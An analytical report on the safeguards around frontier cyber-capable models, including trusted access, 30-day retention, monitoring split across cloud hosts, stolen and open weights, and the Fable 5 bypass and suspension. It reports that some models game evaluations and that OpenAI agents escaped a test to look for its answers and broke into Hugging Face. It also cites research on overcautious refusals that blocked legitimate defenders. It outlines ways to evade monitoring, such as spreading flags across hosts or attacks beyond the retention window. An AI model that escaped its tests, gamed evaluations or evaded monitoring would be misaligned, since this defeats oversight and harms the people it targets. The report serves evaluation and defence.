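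The remaining 40 per cent of assessors get no help. The provider could give them safer answers, but attackers could get those answers too. To guarantee that attackers get no help, the provider must restrict every useful answer to people with a credential that no attacker can obtain.

According to the paper, OpenAI's cyber programmes check identity, trustworthiness, account security and professional role, and Anthropic has described a verification programme for security researchers. An attacker will find it much harder to get a bank to confirm that they work there than to type "I work for a bank".

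An identity document can establish who someone is, and an employer can confirm their role, but even genuine credentials are imperfect evidence of what that person will do with an exploit. Credentials can also end up with the wrong person. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some attempted misuse has involved the theft or misappropriation of business customers' credentials. A thief who takes over an established account also gets its history, which can make the thief look trustworthy.

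Astra's much higher completion rate under trusted access shows how valuable an account could be to an attacker, but not how hard the account is to get. Testers could measure that difficulty by applying on behalf of invented companies, which would test the identity check. They could also test whether the provider notices that a trusted account has become dangerous by handing an approved account to someone else, simulating a stolen key and asking an approved user to stage misuse.

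Checks strict enough to defeat these tests would also exclude some legitimate users. An independent researcher may have no employer to confirm their role, and a small charity may need help before approval arrives. Legitimate users who can't get approval face the filters instead, and the paper cites research that found elevated refusal rates for authorised defensive work. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* cites a company founder who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards intervened. Anthropic said that some users could see about 60 per cent fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1. A tester would need to know whether detection of misuse also changed.

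### Keeping records for 30 days

The monitoring system can compare requests over time only if records of them are kept. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models took effect on June 9, 2026. Anthropic wanted to detect espionage and extortion campaigns, as well as people who send hundreds of slight variations of the same prompt in the hope that one will work. The company already kept records for its consumer plans, so the change affected businesses with zero data retention.

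Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* says the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements for traffic to these models. But according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, Anthropic said it would not apply a similar requirement to the latest version of its Opus model. A customer's choice of model could therefore determine whether reviewers later had any records to examine.

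The 30-day period also limits what the provider can detect. If an attacker spreads a task over six weeks, the early requests may have been deleted before the last ones arrive, unless the system has already flagged them. Testers could stage the same attack over one week and over six weeks and compare the results.

In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz reports that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to pose real risks to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI didn't follow and continued to offer zero data retention to approved customers, though by default it keeps records for monitoring abuse of its API for up to 30 days.

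In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which customers hold both the stored data and the encryption keys. The public beta opened on November 23. Anthropic's automated system analyses recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials. When it finds something suspicious, it creates a report called a Safety Case and alerts the customer.

Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that a Safety Case lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts, but contains no requests or answers. The customer's security team reads the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic receives information about the alert but can't open the conversations, so the customer, rather than Anthropic, has to sort real flags from false ones. That could be a substantial burden for a large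 company with many security engineers.

### Checking a claim to match zero retention

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* makes separate claims about privacy and detection. It says the system gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)" and is still state-of-the-art at preventing misuse.

The first claim is true only in a limited sense. According to Help Net Security, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after transferring the data to the customer's storage. But Metz reports that customers must keep the data for 30 days. Under ordinary zero data retention, a customer could choose to keep nothing. The new system leaves a record that a thief could steal or a court could demand, even though Anthropic doesn't hold it. Anthropic's software also reads the conversations, although its staff can't.

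To check the privacy claim, a tester would need to follow marked test messages through the whole system, including temporary copies, backups and error logs. The tester would also need records of every use of the encryption keys, and proof that the servers are running the version of the software that reviewers inspected. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, discusses remote attestation, a technique that can provide such proof. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the problems that remain. For instance, an inspection in November may not apply to software the provider installs in December.

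To check the claim about detection, testers could run the same staged attacks, mixed with the same harmless work, under three arrangements: records held by Anthropic, records held by the customer, and no records. They would compare the share of attacks detected, the time to detection, the harm done before detection, and the number of false flags. The temporary exception that lets some customers use Fable models without retention could provide the no-records arrangement.

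A small test could easily miss a real difference between the two arrangements. If the new system catches all of 20 staged attacks, its true miss rate could still be about 14 per cent. Testers would need about 140 attacks under each arrangement to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 95 per cent detection rate from an 85 per cent one.

They would also need to know how often the monitoring runs. Metz describes "occasional 15-minute scans", which leaves the time between scans unclear. If a scan runs once a day, an attacker could work for almost 24 hours before the next scan could detect the activity.

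Some of the staged attacks should involve several customers. Anthropic justified retaining records partly by the need to connect activity across accounts, but under the new system each customer holds its own. A test with only one customer can't show whether the monitor would recognise an attack that uses keys stolen from three customers.

Anthropic sends the alert to the customer's security team, which makes sense if an outsider has stolen a key. But the alert could warn the attacker if the misuse comes from someone on that team or if the company is a front for criminals. A tester should stage both of these cases and check whether Anthropic would suspend the account without seeing the conversations or receiving an honest report from the customer.

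OpenAI faces the same difficulty with Private Safety Processing. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. A customer who appeals can choose to share the relevant records. A wrongly banned customer may have to reveal confidential work to get the ban reversed, so testers should measure how long appeals take and how much customers must disclose.

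OpenAI's terms also contain exceptions to zero retention. The company keeps, for manual review, images that its system flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It can also withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content and let people review it. Results from a test under the ordinary zero-retention setting wouldn't apply to those customers, the ones OpenAI has most reason to watch.

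## When another company runs the model or the weights get out

Customers can buy Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The model is the same, but a different company may store the requests, read the flagged ones and close accounts. Results from a test of monitoring or bans on Anthropic's own service therefore may not apply to the other companies' services.

### One model from four sellers

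Anthropic says its policies for Fable "follow the model" onto every cloud platform and that its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic. The table shows how the companies divide the work, according to August to November 2026 versions of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring documentation, and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*.

| | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
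|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who processes requests | Anthropic | AWS | Google | Anthropic |
| Who stores requests and answers | Anthropic | AWS, which doesn't share them with Anthropic | Google, but customers must agree to share them with Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who reviews flagged traffic | Anthropic | AWS | Google; Anthropic also gets the data for abuse monitoring | Anthropic |
| Who can suspend a customer | Anthropic | AWS | Google | Anthropic; Microsoft manages login and billing |
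| Can customers switch off storage? | Eligible ones, temporarily | Eligible ones, until December 31, 2026 | Google says it may not be possible | Eligible ones, temporarily |

On Bedrock, AWS runs automated detection over the stored Fable traffic, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. AWS can then question the customer and suspend access. Google's process is much the same. Anthropic says its own enforcement applies on these platforms too. Without the stored requests, though, it would struggle to spot a slow pattern of misuse on Bedrock and would presumably depend on AWS to notice and act.

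Microsoft leaves most of this work to Anthropic. According to Microsoft, Anthropic runs the model and is the data processor. Some Claude models can run on Microsoft's Azure infrastructure, but Fable runs only on Anthropic's. The results of testing the filters on Anthropic's own service should therefore apply better to Foundry than to the other two clouds, although Foundry customers can also add Microsoft's own guardrails.

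It is less clear who runs the real-time classifiers on Bedrock and Google Cloud. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* describes them as included with the model, but neither AWS's nor Google's abuse-monitoring page names the operator. Some of the filtering probably happens on the cloud companies' servers, because a probe needs the running model's internal signals. After Anthropic replaces a classifier, as it did when Amazon researchers reported a bypass, a tester would need to know when each host received the new one.

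The services also handle blocked requests differently. Anthropic's apps switch to an older model automatically. Foundry doesn't support automatic fallback on the server, so the customer's software has to resend the request to another model. On Bedrock, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a refusal can come with a credit that makes it cheaper to retry the request on Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. A test of how much help a user ends up with could therefore give different results on these services even if the classifiers blocked the same requests.

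These arrangements can change quickly. AWS said in its June launch announcement that Bedrock kept customers' data within AWS. But according to an AWS blog post quoted by InfoQ (2026), data would leave AWS's boundary once a customer opted into retention, and Fable 5 was available only with retention. By November, AWS was storing the data itself and not sharing it with the developer. A June test of misuse detection on Bedrock would therefore describe a different system from the one in place in November, even though the model and the host were the same.

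Microsoft's arrangements are also easy to misread. In July, citing Microsoft's documentation, InfoQ reported that automatic safeguards could flag content for Anthropic to review, so data could leave Azure even when the model ran there. According to its November documentation, Anthropic keeps this flagged content on Azure and stores only operational data, such as classifier scores, on its own systems. This doesn't affect Fable, because Azure doesn't host it.

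The cloud providers monitor Fable much more strictly than most models. For ordinary models, Google logs prompts only when its classifiers detect something suspicious, and it exempts customers with a particular type of contract by default. Microsoft lets some customers apply to modify abuse monitoring on models that Azure sells directly. AWS stores flagged traffic for most OpenAI models but exempts the open-weight ones. A buyer therefore can't assume that anyone is watching for misuse just because a model is hosted on a major cloud.

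Anthropic relies on comparing accounts to detect misuse, which is also harder when records are split between hosts, and no single host can fix this. Suppose each host reviews an account after five flags, and an attacker spreads 12 flagged requests evenly over three hosts. Each host sees only four, so none starts a review. A user banned by one host could also try another. Testers could stage both cases, but they would need permission from every host, and someone would have to compare the hosts' records afterwards.

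### Checking what the host does

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty runtime controls into monitoring, verification and enforcement. On Bedrock, for example, stored traffic supports monitoring, while blocks and suspensions are forms of enforcement. Verification would mean proving that the host runs the promised model and classifiers.

Ansari finds commercial technology in production for fifteen of the twenty controls. That sounds reassuring, but his top rating for readiness requires only that a major provider uses the underlying technology, not that the control would satisfy a regulator. He also finds that the readiness holds only if the host cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. None of the twenty is adequate against a host run by a highly capable state. (The ratings are partly a matter of judgement. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.)

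A dishonest host could lie about which model it runs or fake the proof. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have strong commercial reasons not to, so for Fable mistakes are a more realistic worry. A host might keep using an old classifier, set a classifier's threshold wrongly or fail to send some logs to the detection system. Customers might never notice, because ordinary requests would still work.

Developers' safety frameworks have required little public evidence on this point. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compared eight companies' frameworks as they stood in 2025. At its third safety level, Anthropic's policy required the company to document compliance on both misuse protection and weight security when it deployed models in third-party environments. The institute noted that the policy described outcomes at a high level, without measurable procedures. OpenAI's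 framework gave only illustrative examples of safeguards.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and now states on its support pages that Fable's protections apply on every cloud that hosts the model. This tells customers what Anthropic intends but gives them no way to check whether a particular host complies.

AWS and Google describe their monitoring of Fable but don't give useful test results such as detection rates, false positive rates or the usual time to suspension. FAR.AI ranks models rather than hosts, so its result for Fable 5 doesn't establish that Bedrock's filters work equally well.

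An average across hosts can hide a weak safeguard on one of them. Suppose Tern, the invented coding assistant, blocks 95 per cent of harmful requests on its developer's servers but only 80 per cent on Quay's cloud, which still runs an old classifier. If Quay handles a tenth of the traffic, the overall rate is 93.5 per cent. An attacker can choose Quay, so Tern's developer should publish the 80 per cent figure as well.

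### When someone else holds the weights

Unlike a cloud company, someone who steals the weights has no contract with the developer, and the filters, logs and bans on the developer's servers don't affect what a thief does with a copy. After a theft, any claim that depends on those safeguards no longer holds, however well they did in tests. They still restrain the hosted service's users, but they no longer limit who can use the model's full abilities.

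A developer may not find out immediately that its weights were stolen. If Tern discovers in June that someone copied its weights in March, its customers will have relied for three months on a claim about safeguards that was no longer valid. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to specify which attackers their security is meant to stop, and Anthropic's 2025 policy listed which were in scope and which weren't. A claim about safeguards should include the same list. If the developer doesn't expect to stop a well-funded state from stealing the weights, it can't promise, on the basis of its filters, to limit what that state could do with the model.

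Selling a model through several clouds can add to the risk of theft, because each company that runs the model on its own servers has to protect the weights there.

A copy of the weights keeps its refusal training, but that training is easy to undo because it generally leaves in place what the model learned earlier about software or chemistry. Further training can restore the harmful answers without teaching the model the whole subject again. Ansari notes that a cloud company's external controls can survive this retraining. They help only if the retrained model runs on a cloud that has such controls.

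Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of models with their safeguards deliberately removed are already available on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. An attacker may not need to do any training, because someone else has already done it. The authors want more investment in models that resist tampering and in methods that erase dangerous knowledge. Critics have found that these techniques can weaken useful abilities or fail against a determined user, but the authors think it is too early to dismiss the techniques.

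A model's refusal rate is a poor guide to the danger of publishing its weights. The model might refuse 99 per cent of harmful requests on the day of release and almost none after someone has retrained it. The more relevant test is to remove the safeguards, train the model further as a capable attacker might, and then measure what it can do.

### Worst-case tests before release

OpenAI ran a test of this kind on gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. According to Özcan and colleagues, the company delayed the release in July of that year for additional safety testing. It trained the model to carry out malicious tasks under controlled conditions and compared the resulting danger with that of existing open-weight and closed models. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss wasn't "substantially" more dangerous and published the weights. Hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since, as OpenAI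 assumed in the test.

The design is much better than a refusal test, but it compares each release with existing models, so the standard loosens whenever someone releases a stronger one. If developers treat a 5 per cent increase in dangerous capability as insubstantial, ten such increases compound to 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though each release passes. Including closed models in the comparison can also understate what a release adds, because a closed model may be just as capable but most attackers can reach it only through its filters.

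Özcan and colleagues also object that OpenAI used its own framework, without external oversight. Within weeks, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. In its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, another Chinese developer of open-weight models.

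Governments have since done some of this testing themselves. Moonshot AI, also a Chinese company, offered its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The British and American testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before that deadline.

On ExploitBench, the test built on 41 flaws in Chrome's engine, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that Kimi K3 was more reliable than GLM-5.2 but had no verified successes on the company's harder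 set of tasks.

UK AISI and CAISI also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but with so few attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 39 per cent. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so Kimi K3 would probably do worse against a well-protected company.

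Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. The testers switched off the US models' safeguards to compare capabilities fairly, but an ordinary attacker can't do that. Fable 5's classifiers flagged nearly every attempt on the same test. For someone who can't get past those classifiers, Kimi K3 may well be more useful for developing exploits, even though it is less capable.

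The assessment still didn't test the worst case. The testers don't report training Kimi K3 further for attacks, and they ran only some of their evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model. An attacker with the weights could train the model on past break-ins or give it better tools. The results are best treated as a minimum estimate of what someone with the weights could do.

The size of such a model slows its spread somewhat. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the weights, and that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Even at one byte each, these would need 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Small-time criminals may therefore have to use someone else's server, where the host could filter their requests. Moonshot's licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement,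 which could in principle demand filters. That requirement doesn't apply to purely internal use, and an attacker with enough hardware can ignore it.

### Open-weight and closed models on the same tests

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, compares open-weight and closed models on 17 tests. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable to prompt injection. Attackers compromised the Nvidia model 94.3 per cent of the time, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7 per cent, far above Google's Gemini 4 models.

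The pattern is weaker for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 per cent of cases across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, two closed models did even worse, with Grok 4.7 at 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 per cent. Keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and the differences between developers may matter more.

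iAfrica quotes Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, who says that companies hosting an open-weight model themselves want to know that it has reasonable alignment "by default". The tracker is useful for that purpose. A hospital choosing a model to run on its own servers should care a great deal about a 94.3 per cent compromise rate. The same figure has little bearing on someone who wants the model for an attack, because a person who controls the weights doesn't need to trick the model with hidden instructions. They can retrain it.

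Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed part of the test set, 12 new tests, with Nvidia, whose own model appears in the rankings. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, which suggests that the company's involvement didn't bias the results in its favor.

### How long a hosted safeguard matters

Once an open-weight model can do the same harmful task as a hosted one, an attacker who can run the open-weight model no longer needs to get past the hosted model's filters. The value of those filters therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones.

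In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts per task. The tasks ranged from some a data analyst might manage to others that require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models from February. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier.

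The gap was wider on the simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in cyber tasks. V4-Pro's lag on that test must therefore be more than seven months, so the headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked cyber skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task.

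AISI found the open-weight models much cheaper to use. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could afford about 45 times as many attempts with V4-Pro. Refusals hardly hindered the tests. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and it thinks its estimates of their abilities are probably slightly low.

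If the same lag applied to Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities would arrive between early October 2026 and early January 2027. AISI warns against this kind of prediction. Two closed models released in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps AISI had measured, and open-weight developers may take longer to match them. Kimi K3 was still well behind in July. The estimate also covers only cyber tasks, so it can't be used to judge how long a biology filter will matter.

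A theft would remove the lag for the thief, who would have the newest model at once.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a mathematical model that can help estimate whether they will finish in time. Suppose defenders deploy their protection at an average rate of μ per year, sophisticated attackers obtain an equivalent model at a rate of λ, and the model becomes public after τ years. If both waiting times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that a defender finishes before either event is:

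P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey uses λ = 0.95 as a baseline, which means attackers take a little over a year on average. He meant τ to be the date when the developer itself releases the weights, but AISI's lag can stand in for it. A defender who needs three months on average (μ = 4) has a 65 per cent chance of finishing in time if the lag is four months, and a 76 per cent chance if it is seven. For a defender who needs six months (μ = 2), the chances are 42 and 56 per cent. The inputs are illustrative, but the results suggest that a hosted safeguard gives hospitals and small councils much less protection than it gives companies that install repairs quickly.

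Withholding a model can also delay defenders more than sophisticated attackers. With Commey's baseline rates, 61 per cent of these attackers would have an equivalent model after a year, but only 50 per cent of defenders would. Publishing the weights at the start would give access to the other 39 per cent of sophisticated attackers and the other 50 per cent of defenders. It would also help nearly all opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model. Commey stresses that this doesn't make publication the better choice, because the extra misuse and the inability to recall the weights can outweigh the benefit to defenders.

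The calculation assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. This is reasonable for theft, but a rival's open-weight release reaches both groups on the same day. Commey acknowledges that his model rules out events that affect both groups at once. If rival releases become the main route to an equivalent model, withholding would still delay both groups, but the difference between them would depend mostly on who has the hardware and staff to use it.

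### When the filters stop the defenders

Safeguards on hosted models can also block defenders, as Hugging Face's security team found in July 2026. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that, after attackers used a swarm of AI agents to break into part of the company's systems, the team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading hosted models. The logs contained real attack commands and exploit code, so the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours, where it says such work would usually take days.

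When it published this account, Hugging Face didn't know which model the attackers had used. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the agents were OpenAI models that had broken out of a test and were looking for the test's answers. The defenders therefore faced stricter limits than the models that had attacked them.

Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it didn't name the models that refused. If Fable 5 was one of them, its blocks were probably errors by Anthropic's own standard, which classes log and malware analysis as benign. Krell of Suzu Labs, a security specialist quoted by SC Media, has had similar trouble and still uses Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis of attacks.

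Trusted access might have prevented the refusals, but only if the team had obtained it before the attack. Access also depends on the host, since Google Cloud doesn't support Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. A provider could test how its safeguards affect defenders by giving security teams real attack logs and recording how many requests its filters block and how long an unapproved team waits for access in an emergency. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders to try their hosted models on real malicious files in advance and to keep a local model ready.

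Using a local model also meant that Hugging Face didn't have to send logs containing stolen credentials outside its own servers. But GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models on AISI's tests, and attackers could download it too. Defenders can't use the head start this lag is supposed to give them if the hosted models refuse their requests.

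## Judging a reported bypass: Claude Fable 5 and the severity scales

When someone reports a way past a hosted model's filters, the provider has to decide how serious it is. The right response might be to take the model offline immediately, to retrain a classifier over the next two weeks, or to do nothing because other tools already give the same help. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about one such report, and customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

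### From release to suspension and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. By Thursday, Amazon had told senior US officials that its researchers could get past some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, according to Politico reporting summarised in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Anthropic says the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

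Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive was an export control, a legal restriction on passing sensitive technology to foreigners. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

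Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic could suspend the two models within hours because they ran on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on July 1. Anthropic promised to restore Fable 5 on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible, and was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other US and foreign partners.

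### What the government and Amazon have said

Most of the technical details come from Anthropic, but others have confirmed parts of the story. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites an unnamed source who said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with officials.

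An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. This statement neither supports nor contradicts Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor. Financial Express notes that it is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or because the White House asked, though one of Politico's sources said the government had requested feedback.

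The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. According to Insider.gr's *Amazon*, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials imposed the control reluctantly, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told *Fortune* that the company suddenly got 90 minutes to remove the model and had no earlier warning of a national security threat.

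The two timings may both be right, since a day of talks could have ended in a 90-minute deadline. The claim that nobody had warned Anthropic of a threat is harder to reconcile with a day of persuasion, unless the officials described a problem with the safeguards without calling it a matter of national security. According to Politico, Amodei argued during the talks that the bypass was narrow and didn't unlock the model's abilities in general. So Anthropic seems to have known roughly what Amazon had found but disagreed about how much it mattered.

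Officials may also have had a concern that Anthropic's tests don't address. Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the same method, though it was unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic disputed the suggestion, saying that the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company and that it blocks its products inside China. That block doesn't rule out use by a group operating from elsewhere, but without published evidence the suspicion deserves little weight.

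The government's statements about lifting the export controls do not make clear whether officials had come to accept that the bypass was minor, or still thought it serious and were satisfied with the repair. In a letter reported by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases, and to report malicious activity (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, The Straits Times). Lutnick also said in a post that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

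The directive also suited the problem poorly. A ban on foreign nationals would have left the bypass open to any American criminal with an account. Jimmy Goodrich, a senior fellow at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, called the directive "not well thought-out" and pointed out that it stopped even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research. Anthropic couldn't apply the ban selectively, so in practice the order cut off everyone's access to the model, which did close the bypass.

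### What weaker models could do

Anthropic says it spent the next two weeks reviewing Amazon's evidence with the company and the government. It tested whether less capable models could produce what the researchers had got from Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the single exploit demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced it.

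If these results are right, nobody needed Fable 5 to get the information in Amazon's report. An attacker could have used Haiku 4.5 for the demonstration, without getting past the strictest filters Anthropic had released. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also describes the bypass as minor at most, but notes that this judgement is based on very limited knowledge.

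However, the tests compare particular outputs, and the government had to worry about the technique. A technique that has produced only information available elsewhere might also unlock more dangerous capabilities. To find out whether Amazon's technique could, testers would apply it to a set of flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic says that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but doesn't say whether anyone tried to make it do so.

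The result also depends on how Anthropic ran the comparison. A model will find a flaw much more easily if the tester gives it the right file than if it has to search a large program, and a tester can truthfully say that a model "finds" a flaw even if it succeeds only once in 50 attempts. Anthropic's post omits the number of attempts, how much the weaker models were told about where to look, and whether their safeguards were on. An outsider would need these details and the list of vulnerabilities to repeat the comparison, though a company might reasonably withhold the list until the software's owners have fixed the flaws.

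Part of Anthropic's verdict fits its published scope, which treats finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk. But the scope treats exploit development as high-risk, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Code that demonstrates a flaw is real is far from a finished attack tool, so Anthropic may have had good reason to treat it as less serious. Even so, the exploit code looks more like a failure of the safeguard Anthropic described than the list of vulnerabilities does.

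### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic also reports a favourable verdict from the US government testers at CAISI, but its post does not include their results.

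The figure measures only how well the classifier blocks one known technique. It would be more informative alongside the number of attempts and results for rewordings that weren't in the training data, because a classifier can learn to recognise the exact examples in a report and still miss a new version of the technique.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* reports no universal jailbreak on Fable 5 in July, after the repair. But by Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique was far too narrow to count as universal, so Fable 5 could have received a perfect score even if the technique still worked.

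The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase, which makes the repair hard to judge. A company that reports a 99 per cent block rate after a repair should also report the false positive rate before and after it.

The fallback makes the repair look even stranger. Opus 4.8, which answers the blocked requests in Anthropic's apps, is one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Some users who trigger the new classifier may therefore get much the same information from the older model, unless its own safeguards block it. This makes little difference if the information was harmless, as Anthropic believes. The repair would be worth its drawbacks mainly if the technique could also have unlocked abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, a possibility that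 Anthropic's published tests leave open.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The two sides disagreed partly about facts, but they also had no shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three groups: minor ones, which unlock only requests inside the safety margin; narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour; and universal ones. It classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor. These labels describe how far a technique reaches into the blocked material, but not how many people could use it or how soon.

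In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a fuller system, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Anthropic was working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use Mythos models to defend software. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). An assessor first scores the jailbreak on four axes.

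Capability gain, which Anthropic also calls uplift, is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with tools already available, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score is lower if the jailbreak produces many wrong answers that only an expert could tell from the right ones, because the attacker still needs expertise.

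Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. One that works on many lets an attacker repeat the attack at scale and is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack.

Ease of weaponization measures how much effort and skill an attacker who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. Skill here means skill with language models. Hacking expertise falls under capability gain, so a jailbreak could turn a novice into a competent hacker but still require extensive prompting experience.

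Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get the technique. A method gets the full score if it is already public, and 0 if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

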